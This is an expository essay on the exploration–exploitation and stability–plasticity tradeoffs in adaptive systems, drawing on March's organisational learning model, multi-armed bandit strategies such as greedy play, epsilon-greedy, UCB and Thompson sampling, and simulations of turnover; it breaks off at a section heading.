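# Why adaptive systems fail when they only seek novelty or only protect what they have

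## The two extremes and the terms needed to compare them

An adaptive system changes its behaviour or make-up in response to experience. Examples include companies, populations of bacteria and computer programs that learn by trial and error. Such a system has limited effort to divide between trying things of unknown value and using what already works, and researchers in several fields have argued that neglecting either does harm. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the paper usually cited, by the organisation theorist James March (1991), calls the first activity exploration and the second exploitation. March uses exploration to cover search, experimentation, risk taking and play, and exploitation to cover refinement, production, efficiency and execution.

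March argued that systems that only explore are likely to spend resources on experiments without getting much out of them, and end up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". Systems that only exploit are likely to settle into stable but inferior habits, which persist because a better alternative is too different from current practice to reach through small improvements. March concluded that an appropriate balance between exploring and exploiting is a primary factor in whether a system survives and prospers.

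March used the word "likely" in both halves of his claim, which concerns tendencies. He supported it with reasoning and simulations, not with a count of failed firms. Two years later, in *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) supplied a mechanism for each half. In the "failure trap", an organisation tries something new and it disappoints, because most new ideas are bad and even good ones work poorly until people have had practice with them. Expectations fall more slowly than they rise, so the organisation drops the idea and tries another, which also disappoints. In the "success trap", practice makes an organisation better at what it already does. It then gives up more by doing anything else, so it practises the same thing still more. Levinthal and March illustrate over-specialised competence with Ford, which drove down the cost of the Model T and then had to shut its plant for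 a considerable time to change over to the Model A.

March thought too much exploitation was the more common danger. The returns from exploitation come sooner and more reliably than those from exploration, and they occur closer to the people who did the work. A system that learns from its own results therefore tends to drift towards exploitation, even where that is ruinous in the long run.

### Choosing actions and keeping what was learned

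March's lists are too loose for comparing a firm with a computer program, so narrower definitions help. Exploration means trying options whose results are uncertain, giving up something now to learn or find something useful later. Exploitation means using the option that looks best on present knowledge. Both definitions depend on what the chooser knows, so ordering the same dish is exploration for a newcomer to a restaurant and exploitation for a regular.

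A second pair of terms, stability and plasticity, describes a learner's memory rather than its choices. Stability is the ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is the ability to go on learning new things. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines stability more precisely as resilience to forgetting useful skills. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability from immutability. A learner can overwrite an outdated belief without losing stability, which it loses only when a change damages an ability that still applies or that it may need again. Neural networks can fail at both stability and plasticity, through catastrophic forgetting (new training abruptly destroys old skills) and loss of plasticity (long training gradually wears away the ability to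 learn anything new).

The two pairs are distinct, although each contrasts something new with something old, because an agent can explore widely and remember nothing. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards), calls a failure of roughly this kind "detachment". An agent that earns a reward for reaching new places can leave one promising frontier for another, stay away too long and forget how to get back. The paper hypothesizes that many earlier exploration methods suffered from this.

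An agent can also remember a great deal while continuing to try new actions. The method in *Go-Explore* (2019) archives every interestingly different situation the agent has reached, along with a way back to each. The agent returns to a stored situation without experimenting on the way, then tries new moves from there.

The pairs affect each other. *Counter-Inferential Behavior in Natural and Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Dolgikh, 2025) describes how action affects memory. Repeating known actions preserves current knowledge, while exploring brings in new inputs that the memory must absorb. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how memory affects action. In its experiments, language-model agents repeatedly tried to improve a program, and an automatic judge scored each version. Agents that carried their whole history forward began with edits of around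 100 lines, but after using four dollars of computing, a lone agent was changing only a few lines at a time.

Tan and colleagues then took searches that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and ran each for 30 more proposals per agent, once with the agents' history intact and once with everything deleted except the best program so far. A single agent gained 1.6 per cent with its history and 4.5 per cent without it. A team of four agents that could see each other's programs gained 1.4 and 9.2 per cent respectively. The runs without history also cost little more than half as much, because the agents had less text to reread. Each average comes from three runs, and the team's 9.2 per cent has a standard deviation of 6.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The deletion was also not a complete reset, because the surviving program preserved most of the earlier progress. *Go-Explore*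 uses its archive as a set of starting points, whereas in Tan and colleagues' searches the record of past attempts helped shape every new proposal, and the agents became more cautious in what they proposed.

### Two coins

Comparing such different systems requires some terms from reinforcement learning and information theory. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the result. In the standard setup, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

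Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, left and right, by tossing a coin. If the coin is fair, the agent's policy is 50/50. If heads means left and the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the policy is 90/10.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands on one side 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Engineers who want an agent to keep experimenting often reward it for the entropy of its policy.

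Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution with probabilities p and an old one with probabilities q, it is the sum of p log₂(p/q). An agent that moves from the fair coin to the 90/10 coin has moved 0.53 bits, while one that makes the opposite change has moved 0.74 bits. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence therefore depends on the direction of the change. If the old policy never chose to go right, the divergence is infinite for any new policy that sometimes does. A penalty on KL divergence from an old policy therefore forbids any action the old policy never took, but only discourages other changes.

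Information gain is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs, measured as the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once, believing it equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 90 per cent of the time. Heads raises the probability that the coin is biased from 50 to 64 per cent, a gain of 0.06 bits. Tails lowers it from 50 to 17 per cent, a gain of 0.35 bits. The overall chance of heads is 70 per cent, so the expected gain from one toss is about 0.15 bits.

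Now suppose the agent already knows that the coin is fair. Each toss is still as unpredictable as a coin toss can be, but the information gain is zero. An agent that seeks unpredictable results would therefore value tossing this coin, while an agent that seeks information would not, even though "novelty" might describe what either one seeks. For the same reason, a random policy may not explore at all. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two options learns nothing if it already knows their values.

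The same mathematics can also define plasticity more narrowly than above. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) builds on a proposal by Abel and colleagues that plasticity is the information flowing from an agent's observations to its actions. By this measure, an agent has no plasticity if nothing it observes can change what it does, however much it stores.

In practice a designer rarely picks 90/10 directly. The simplest rule, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the best estimated reward most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. With two actions, ε = 0.2 produces the 90/10 policy, because half of the random picks are also the action with the best estimate. Another rule, Boltzmann exploration, gives actions with higher estimated rewards a higher probability, and a "temperature" sets how evenly it spreads the choices. In Murphy's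 comparison, the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1 gives 88/12 when the estimated rewards are 6 and 4, but 55/45 when they are 5.1 and 4.9, because the estimates are nearly equal. The ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 gives 95/5 in both cases. Two agents can both count as "mostly exploiting" and still spread their experiments very differently.

### What "pure" means, and where the best point lies

We can score each of a system's options as w times its novelty plus (1 − w) times how well it preserves what the system has. Pure novelty-seeking is the case w = 1, in which the system gives no weight to using or keeping what it has found. Pure protection of prior states is the case w = 0, in which the system only preserves its present behaviour, knowledge or surroundings. A system that gives even a small weight to the other aim is not pure in this sense. For example, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01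 looks almost entirely conservative, yet over a million steps it will take the less favoured of two actions about 5,000 times. That is plenty to discover a mistake, if the world is simple and the mistake is survivable. A system's failure when one weight is exactly zero may therefore be only weak evidence that it would fail when that weight is small.

Dolgikh uses a similar scheme, with one reward for keeping a model of the world stable and a competing one for updating it. If the stability reward dominates, the system avoids or reinterprets new evidence, and if the adaptability reward dominates, it keeps rebuilding its model in response to noise. The scheme is purely conceptual, and Dolgikh deliberately leaves open the formula that combines the two rewards. It can therefore be used to predict how an unbalanced system will fail, but not to find the best weighting.

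The failure of both extremes does not show where the best mix lies. Suppose a system's success is w(1 − w)⁹. Success is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, and highest at w = 0.1, far from the middle. Other formulas could put the peak at 0.001 or 0.98. March was aware of this and wrote of an "appropriate" balance whose optimum was hard to determine. Levinthal and March also judged the precise mix hard to specify. People who cite the failure of both extremes as an argument for moderation are adding the assumption that the best mix lies near the middle.

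The best balance between exploration and exploitation can also change. An agent that keeps picking random actions at a fixed rate, ε, keeps adding to its regret, the expected reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start. Murphy explains that the usual fix is to reduce ε towards zero over time. The agent would have failed if it had started very near pure exploitation, but ending up there is right if the environment doesn't change and the agent has learned enough.

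Theorists disagree about whether exploration and exploitation lie on a single scale. March treated them as competing for scarce resources, so that more of one means less of the other. Other organisation theorists treat them as independent activities that a firm might increase at the same time. Chanda and McKelvey (2020) returned to March's model in *Back to the basics* and concluded that both views are admissible, under different assumptions. If the activities are independent, there is no midpoint between them.

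### What has to stay the same

The biologist Michael Levin opens *Self-Improvising Memory* (2024) with a paradox about the same two extremes. A species that fails to change will die out, but one that changes also ceases to exist, because what survives is no longer that species. Levin applies the paradox to individuals too. A person cannot learn or grow without changing, but the earlier self is in some sense gone after the change.

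Levin holds that the puzzle rests on pure logic. That seems too strong for the first half, since an unchanging species dies out only if its surroundings change or its rivals improve. The second half depends on how strictly one defines being the same species. Levin loosens the definition by treating a self as a process instead of a thing. On this view, living things preserve the significance of a memory rather than its details. Levin gives the example of a caterpillar, which largely takes its brain apart as it becomes a butterfly yet keeps some of what it learned. The butterfly drinks nectar and has no use for a lesson about where to find leaves, so the lesson has to survive in a more general form, as something about food.

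Whether or not one accepts Levin's wider theory of mind, the paradox loses its grip once someone specifies what is to be kept. The same goes for March's claim, which is too general to test until one has settled four things about a particular system:

- **What it varies.** This might be its actions, its beliefs, its genes or the strengths of its internal connections. A system can hold one of these fixed while changing another freely.
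- **What it protects.** An agent that guards its surroundings may need to change its own behaviour constantly to do so, whereas an agent that guards its behaviour may let its surroundings fall apart.
- **How each extreme fails.** Some failures are a slow waste of effort and others are sudden and permanent. The period matters as well, because a firm in a success trap can look healthy for years.
- **What sets the balance.** It may be a number that an engineer chose, a schedule, natural selection or competition. If it is the system's own short-term results, March's argument predicts a drift towards exploitation.

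## A gambler choosing between two slot machines

A game of chance is the simplest test of March's claim. A gambler faces a row of slot machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and has to decide which lever to pull each time. Slot machines are nicknamed one-armed bandits, so mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem and each option an arm. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces the problem to work from 1933 on medical trials. A doctor has several treatments of unknown value, and wants to cure as many patients as possible while finding out which treatment is best. Websites face the same problem when they choose which headline to show, and researchers now also use it to test language models.

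*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version of the problem, which makes three assumptions. The player sees the reward from the chosen machine but not what the others would have paid. Each machine's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no single pull can do much damage, unlike a choice that cannot be undone.

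Suppose a player has 10,000 pulls to divide between two slot machines. The good machine pays one coin with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4, but the player doesn't know these probabilities. Always pulling the good machine would earn 6,000 coins on average. Regret is the expected shortfall from that figure, which is the expected value of μ\*T − Σμ(aₜ), where T is the number of pulls, μ\* is the best machine's average payout and μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the machine chosen at pull t. Each pull of the bad machine earns 0.2 fewer coins on average than a pull of the good one, so regret in this game is 0.2 times the expected number of pulls of the bad machine.

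### Random, stubborn and greedy players

A player who picks at random pulls the bad machine about 5,000 times and has a regret of 1,000. So does a player who always pulls whichever machine has had fewer pulls, which is about as close as this game gets to pure novelty-seeking. Both players gather enough information to choose well but never use it. After 100 pulls of each machine, the bad one has the better record in only about 0.2 per cent of games.

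A player at the other extreme picks one machine at random and never leaves it. This player loses either nothing or 2,000, which again averages 1,000.

A greedy player at least uses the results. This player tries each machine once, then always pulls the one with the better average so far. The good machine has a 0.4 probability of paying nothing on its first pull, and the bad machine has a 0.4 probability of paying a coin, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of games. The good machine's average is then 0. The bad machine's average will fall from 1 towards 0.4, but it can never reach 0 after one payout, so the player pulls the bad machine for the rest of the game. This costs an average of 0.2 coins on each of 9,999 pulls, or about 2,000 coins. Averaged over all games, the loss is 16 per cent of 2,000, or 320 coins per game.

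The true figure is higher, because greedy play can go wrong in other ways. In 24 per cent of games neither machine pays at first. If the player breaks ties at random, they stay for good with the first machine that pays, which is the bad one four times in ten. This raises the minimum average loss to about 510. Greedy play still does better than random play on average, since more than half of all games end on the good machine, but a player stuck on the bad machine earns less than one who pulls at random.

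The mistake lasts because some of the player's errors are harder to correct than others. A player who overrates a machine keeps pulling it, and its observed average payout falls to the true one. A player who underrates a machine stops pulling it, and so stops getting the data that would reveal the error. Levinthal and March's success trap depends on a firm getting better at its old habits with practice. The gambler doesn't get better at pulling a lever, but the lack of data is enough to cause the trap.

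Accidents of this kind are rarer when the machines differ more. For machines that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) puts the chance of failing to find the better one at 1 per cent or more. But each wrong pull costs 0.8 coins on average, so even a 1 per cent chance of failure means an expected loss of about 80 coins over 10,000 pulls.

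A longer trial at the start also helps, but its length is hard to choose. Suppose the player of the original game pulls each machine n times and then commits to the one with the better average, tossing a coin if they tie. With n = 10, the player commits to the bad machine in about 19 per cent of games and the regret is about 373. With n = 100, the regret is about 24, including 20 from the trial itself. With n = 1,000, the trial alone adds 200 to the regret. The best trial therefore takes up roughly 2 per cent of the game, which is much closer to pure exploitation than to pure exploration.

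The right n depends on the gap between the machines, which the player doesn't know. If they paid 0.51 and 0.49, a trial with n = 100 would pick the wrong one 39 per cent of the time. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that no trial of fixed length is long enough for every game. Whatever the length, there are machines on which a player who is greedy after the trial has linear regret, meaning that the loss grows in proportion to the number of pulls. With sublinear regret, the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

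### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how slowly regret can grow. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives their bound for machines that pay 0 or 1. In the long run, regret is at least ln T times the sum, over all inferior machines, of

(μ\* − μ) / kl(μ, μ\*).

Here μ is the worse machine's payout probability and kl is the KL divergence between the two machines' payouts, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. In the example, kl(0.4, 0.6) is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.0811. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the bound's leading term is 0.2/0.0811 × 9.21, or about 23. That corresponds to about 114 pulls of the worse machine.

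The logarithm arises from how much the player loses by giving up on the wrong machine. Before abandoning the bad machine, the player has to rule out the possibility that it is really the better one and pays slightly more than 0.6. Abandoning the better machine would lose an amount proportional to T, so the player can accept only about a 1/T probability of that mistake. Reaching that confidence takes about ln T units of evidence, which here is 9.21. Each pull of the bad machine supplies 0.0811 units on average, so the player needs about 114 pulls.

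The bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as T grows without limit, so 23 is not a minimum for a game of 10,000 pulls. For a game of 100 pulls, the same formula gives 11.4, which is more than the 10 a random player would lose. The bound also applies only to strategies that do well on every set of machines. It doesn't apply to a player who always pulls the left-hand lever, who has no regret if the good machine is on the left.

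Kaufmann and Garivier complain that practitioners often mistake the Lai–Robbins bound for a floor that no strategy can beat. They say it matters only when a game is so long that any reasonable strategy has almost certainly found the best machine. In *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz simulated a good strategy on six machines that paid between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time. Its regret stayed far below the Lai–Robbins curve unless the game was extremely long. They also proved that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the player cannot yet tell the machines apart. The slow logarithmic growth comes only in a final phase, which many applications may never reach.

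Another lower bound holds for games of any length, provided the number of pulls, T, is at least the number of machines, K. For every strategy, some set of K machines produces a regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is about 7 for two machines and 10,000 pulls. The machines that are hardest to tell apart in time have a gap in average payout of around √(K/T), or about 0.014 in this example. Larger gaps soon become obvious, and when the gap is smaller, the gambler loses little by choosing the wrong machine.

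### Three ways to keep exploring

**Epsilon-greedy.** Adding even a tiny probability ε of a random pull to greedy play keeps the player from being trapped permanently. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the game opens with the unlucky 16 per cent case. The player will randomly pull the good machine after about 200 pulls, having lost about 40 coins by then. That pull pays with probability 0.6, and if it does, the good machine's average rises to 0.5, which is usually enough for the player to return to it.

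But half of the random pulls go to the bad machine, so a player with a fixed ε loses at least 0.1 × ε coins per pull, however much the player has learned. With ε = 0.1, the loss is at least 100 coins over 10,000 pulls and 10,000 over a million, while the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound rises only from 23 to 34. Regret at a fixed exploration rate therefore grows linearly, as it does for random and greedy players, though it may grow much more slowly.

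The usual fix, reducing ε over time, fails if the reduction is too fast. If ε were 1/t² at pull t, the player would make fewer than two random pulls on average even in an endless game, and could still get stuck. Slivkins gives a schedule in which ε shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), which keeps regret to the order of T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. On the two machines, this schedule's random pulls would cost about 170 coins in the first 10,000 pulls, compared with 100 for a constant ε of 0.1. Over a million pulls, they would cost about 4,400 coins, compared with 10,000. A player who knew the gap could choose a better schedule, but Jedor and colleagues consider the need to know it a barrier to using the method in practice.

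**Upper confidence bounds.** Epsilon-greedy gives a machine that has failed a thousand times the same share of random pulls as one that has failed once. A player can instead score each machine by the highest payout rate that is still plausible, and pull the machine with the highest score. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits the idea to Lai and Robbins. In UCB1, the version Slivkins describes, the score is the machine's average plus a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the player has pulled that machine.

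In the unlucky opening, each machine has had one pull, so both margins are 4.29. The good machine scores 0 + 4.29 and the bad one 1 + 4.29, so the player pulls the bad one again. Its margin drops to 3.03, so its score is now at most 4.03. That is below the good machine's 4.29, so the fourth pull goes to the good machine. An underrated machine keeps its wide margin while the player ignores it, and the other machine's margin shrinks with each pull, so the player eventually returns to the underrated one.

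The player keeps pulling the bad machine only while the margins are wide enough to hide the gap between the two machines. If both averages sat exactly at their true values, the two scores would balance when the bad machine had had about 310 of the 10,000 pulls, a loss of 62 coins. Slivkins's argument gives a weaker guarantee. With near certainty, the bad machine gets at most about 8 ln T / 0.2² pulls in a game of T pulls. For 10,000 pulls, that limit is 1,842, a loss of 368 coins, which is slightly worse than the 320 coins in the first calculation for greedy play. For a million pulls, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about 550 coins, compared with 32,000 for greedy play.

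Narrower margins do better. Kaufmann and Garivier say that √(ln t / 2n) is safe in practice when rewards are 0 or 1. The leading term of the regret then falls to ln T / (2 × 0.2), or 23.0, which almost equals the Lai–Robbins figure, but only because the payout rates are close to one half. In *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, Garivier and Cappé (2011) compute the margin from KL divergence and prove that this reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for all machines that pay 0 or 1. For machines that pay 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the time, the leading term is nearly eight times smaller with their margin than with √(ln t / 2n).

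**Thompson sampling** is the oldest method and comes from the 1933 work on medical trials. The player pulls each machine with the probability that it is the best. The player starts by believing that every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and updates this belief after each pull. To choose a machine, the player draws a random rate for each machine from the current beliefs about it, then pulls the machine with the higher rate.

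After the unlucky opening, the good machine has one failure and the bad machine one success. The good machine still has a one in six chance of getting the higher draw. If the player keeps pulling the bad machine, beliefs about its success rate will concentrate around 0.4. Beliefs about the good machine stay spread out, and a draw from them exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6², or 36 per cent. Learning about the bad machine therefore makes a return to the good one more likely. Once the player has a clear idea of both rates, the draws hardly vary, so exploration decreases without a schedule. Kaufmann and Garivier report that Thompson sampling also reaches the Lai–Robbins bound in simple models such as this one, although the first analysis of its regret came only in 2012.

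The growth rates matter more in longer games. The last column below shows how many times larger each formula's value becomes when a game goes from 10,000 pulls to 10 million.

| Player | Growth of regret with T | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random, greedy, or fixed ε | T | 1,000 |
| ε shrinking on Slivkins's schedule | T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) | about 120 |
| UCB1, worst case over all gaps | √(T log T) | about 42 |
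| UCB1 or Thompson sampling, for a given gap | log T | 1.75 |

### When the payoffs drift

All of these rates apply only if the machines never change. Suppose they swap payout rates after 10,000 pulls. A player who had settled on the good machine has seen it average 0.6. At the new rate of 0.4, that average takes another 10,000 pulls to drop to 0.5. If the other machine's recorded average is 0.4, a greedy player will probably never switch, because old results at 0.6 combined with new ones at 0.4 average more than 0.4.

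The player can respond by giving old results less weight and continuing to explore indefinitely. Both are wasteful if nothing changes. But if changes keep coming at a steady rate without warning, the player loses some reward in detecting each one, and no player can reduce the average loss per pull to zero compared with someone who is told of every change. A fixed exploration rate, a flaw in the original game, then becomes reasonable. The best rate depends on the kind of change. Slivkins distinguishes rewards that move only slightly from one pull to the next, rewards that jump a few times, rewards that wander at random and rewards that an opponent picks to fool the player.

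Payoffs can also change because of what the player does. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) considers options that lose value with use ("rotting") and options that gain it ("rising"). It proves that in both cases a greedy player can have linear regret even when that player knows exactly how the payoffs work. Exploring to gather information wouldn't help such a player, who fails because they look only one step ahead. Rising payoffs resemble the new ideas in Levinthal and March's failure trap, which work poorly until people have had practice with them.

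### When greedy play is enough

*Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) notes that greedy play avoids burdening today's users for the sake of future ones, which may be unethical in medicine. Crowds can also behave like a single greedy player without anyone directing them, as when each customer reads all the past reviews and buys whatever looks best. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that such crowds can get stuck even with many initial samples or when individuals are modestly optimistic or pessimistic.

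A short game with many machines favours greedy play. When a greedy player's favourite machine pays out poorly, its average falls and the player switches to another, so poor results lead to exploration. With two machines there may be no good alternative, but with hundreds there are probably several nearly as good as the best. Jedor and colleagues found in simulations that greedy players often settled on one of these while players using upper confidence bounds were still working through their initial trials. For options that lie along a continuous scale, such as prices, the guarantee they proved for greedy play is better than that of a leading alternative up to about 12,000 rounds. Such guarantees don't measure actual performance, but their experiments also favoured greedy play, even in moderately long games.

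*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) explains why the length of the game matters. Players who explore lose coins by doing so throughout every game, whereas greedy players lose heavily only in the games where they get stuck. Suppose a greedy player had a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck on a machine that was 0.2 coins worse per pull, and otherwise lost nothing. The player's expected loss would stay below the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound for the two machines until about 240 million pulls.

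A player can also learn about both options without deliberately exploring, if the cases vary enough. In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before each choice, called the context, such as a patient's age and medical history. If patients vary enough, each of two drugs will look best for some of them, so a greedy doctor, who always prescribes the apparent best, will keep learning about both. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that regret under greedy play then grows at the slowest possible rate for two options whose rewards depend linearly on the context. Raghavan and colleagues proved that when contexts contain a little random noise, the regret of greedy play, averaged over the player's prior beliefs, is within logarithmic factors of the best possible, because its data are rich enough to simulate a shorter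 run of any other method.

Researchers disagree about how often real problems are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a test by other researchers on 524 public datasets, in which greedy play beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400. Jedor and colleagues doubt that the condition holds in many practical settings, and *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) calls the assumptions behind the proofs very strong. Bastani and colleagues propose a method called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy, tests statistically whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they are not.

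Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy play succeeds in the long run, for problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns. It depends on whether there is a "decoy", another possible world in which an inferior option is the best one but pays exactly what it pays in reality. For the two machines, one decoy is a world where the good machine pays 0.2 and the bad one 0.4. A player who pulls only the bad machine sees payouts at a rate of 0.4 in both worlds, so can never find out which is real. If the player knows in advance that the two rates add up to 1, a rate of 0.4 on one machine implies 0.6 on the other, so no decoy exists and the player switches to the good machine.

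Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all instances of three widely studied structures: rewards that are linear in an option's features, rewards that follow a polynomial curve, and rewards that are similar for similar options. They found none in linear problems with varied contexts, which agrees with Bastani and colleagues. Any reasonable method succeeds when there is no decoy, so long-run success by greedy play is a sign that the problem was easy.

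These results are consistent with greedy play doing well in short games. "Failure" here means that the player has a positive chance of getting stuck for ever, and Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that this chance may be very small. Their theorem is a strong argument against greedy play in a system that will run indefinitely. For a game of known length, the player also needs to know how likely they are to get stuck and how much they would lose if they did.

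### When only the final choice counts

Pure exploration is right when rewards during a trial don't matter. Kaufmann and Garivier give the example of a company that tests versions of its website on some visitors and then shows the winner to a much larger audience. The company accepts some lost sales during the test and wants only to pick the best version, a task known as best-arm identification. It can fix the number of trials in advance and try to make an error as unlikely as possible, or fix the acceptable risk of error and try to finish quickly.

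A player with 200 free pulls should divide them equally between the machines, which leaves the same 0.2 per cent chance of error as before. A player trying to minimise regret would favour the machine that was ahead, and so learn less about the other. If the player must instead keep the risk of error below 1 per cent whatever the payout rates are, a formula in Kaufmann and Garivier implies an average of at least 224 pulls. The number is higher than 200 because the player doesn't know the gap between the payout rates and has to allow for it being smaller than it looks.

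A player in such a trial gives no weight to reward, but is not a pure novelty-seeker, because the aim is to find a machine to use afterwards. With more than two machines, a novelty-seeker would keep returning to whichever had been tried least. In the best trial, the player spends most pulls on the leading machine and its closest rivals, and leaves the plainly bad machines alone despite knowing their payout rates least precisely.

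## A simulated organisation with fast and slow learners

March built a simulation of a 50-member organisation to study exploration and exploitation. The members learn only from each other, through a shared stock of rules and received wisdom that March called the code. Unlike the gambler, who learns alone and directly from payouts, they never test their beliefs against the world.

### How the model works

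Reality consists of 30 facts, or "dimensions", each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each member's belief about a fact is 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). These beliefs start out random, so a typical member is right about ten facts, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The code also has an entry for each fact, and every entry starts at 0.

In each period, members learn from the code. Where the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p1. At the same time, the code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If the code differs from this group's majority view on a fact, its entry stays the same with probability (1 − p2)ᵏ, where k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code on that fact minus the number who don't. With p2 = 0.5, the entry has a 50 per cent chance of changing when k = 1 and an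 87.5 per cent chance when k = 3.

Both kinds of learning reduce disagreement until the members and the code all share the same beliefs, right or wrong, and nothing changes after that. March measured the organisation's knowledge at that point, averaging 80 runs for each setting.

Organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly, and those that also had a fast-learning code did best by far. When members adopted the code quickly, a slower-learning code gave better results.

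### Why slow learners help

The code can learn only from members who disagree with it. If a member is right where the code is wrong, the code has to adopt the correct belief before that member conforms. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) reduces the model to a single fact, which makes the outcome easy to calculate.

Suppose the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each period, the code picks up the correct belief with probability q, and everyone eventually becomes right. With probability p(1 − q), the code fails to learn and the member conforms, so the correct belief disappears for good. Otherwise the race continues. The chance that everyone ends up right is therefore

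q / (p + q − pq).

With a fast code (q = 0.9), this probability is 99 per cent for a slow member (p = 0.1) and 91 per cent for a fast one (p = 0.9). With a slow code (q = 0.1), it falls to 53 per cent for the slow member and 11 per cent for the fast one. Adopting the code's beliefs quickly does lasting damage while the code is wrong, but only spreads the truth sooner once the code is right.

A faster code is always better in Jo's formula, but not in March's simulation. This is probably because the formula has only one fact, so a better-informed member must be right about it. The simulation has 30 facts, and the better-informed members are still wrong about many of them. A fast code copies those mistakes, and fast members adopt them before anyone can correct the code.

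March also divided the members into fast learners, with p1 = 0.9, and slow learners, with p1 = 0.1. At every average rate he tried, the mixed organisation ended up knowing more than a uniform one. Jo's version shows why. Suppose two members are right and q = 0.5. If both conform at a rate of 0.5, the organisation ends up right 76 per cent of the time. If one conforms at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the figure rises to 91 per cent. It would still be about 91 per cent without the fast member, so the result depends almost entirely on the slow one.

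March found that before the organisation settled down, slow learners contributed most of the gains from variety, but fast learners got most of the benefit. Members therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly when others learn fast, and an organisation that lets people choose their own rates may end up with too few slow learners.

### Staff turnover and a changing reality

March then let members leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who held random beliefs. If members adopted the code slowly, turnover reduced the code's knowledge after 20 periods. Disagreement already lasted long enough for the code to learn from it, and newcomers left before they had learned much. If members adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what the old-timers knew. Members'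 average knowledge fell as turnover rose.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, reproduced March's results and extended the model. When reality was fixed, the best turnover rate was around 1 per cent per period, or one person every two periods in an organisation of 50. The best rate was about ten times higher when members adopted the code quickly than when they adopted it slowly.

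Jo's formulas show how turnover can both help and harm. In one example, an organisation has one member, p and q are both 0.5, and the member starts out right and the code wrong. Without turnover, the member ends up right 67 per cent of the time. If a newcomer with a random belief replaces the member in 1 per cent of periods, the long-run figure rises to 99 per cent, because a newcomer eventually brings in the correct belief and the code keeps it. The figure falls to 91 per cent with 10 per cent turnover, 67 per cent with 50 per cent turnover, and 50 per cent, the same as chance, if a newcomer arrives every period. The code still ends up right at all these turnover rates, but at the higher ones too few people stay long enough to learn from it.

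Turnover matters more when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then sank to the level of chance. Once everybody agrees, nobody can supply a correction, so beliefs stay fixed while reality changes. At this rate of change, fixed beliefs lose half their advantage over guessing every 17 periods. When 10 per cent of members left each period, the code's knowledge stayed moderate throughout the simulation. March warned that turnover would help much less if the organisation hired people who already agreed with its code.

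The best rate of turnover rises with the rate of change. In Jo's one-member organisation, if reality takes a new random value in 1 per cent of periods, the best turnover is 11 per cent and the member is right 81 per cent of the time. If reality changes in 10 per cent of periods, the best turnover is 26 per cent, but the member is right only 61 per cent of the time. Turnover helps the organisation follow a changing world, but the more turnover there is, the less experience the member has on average.

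### Why success crowds out exploration

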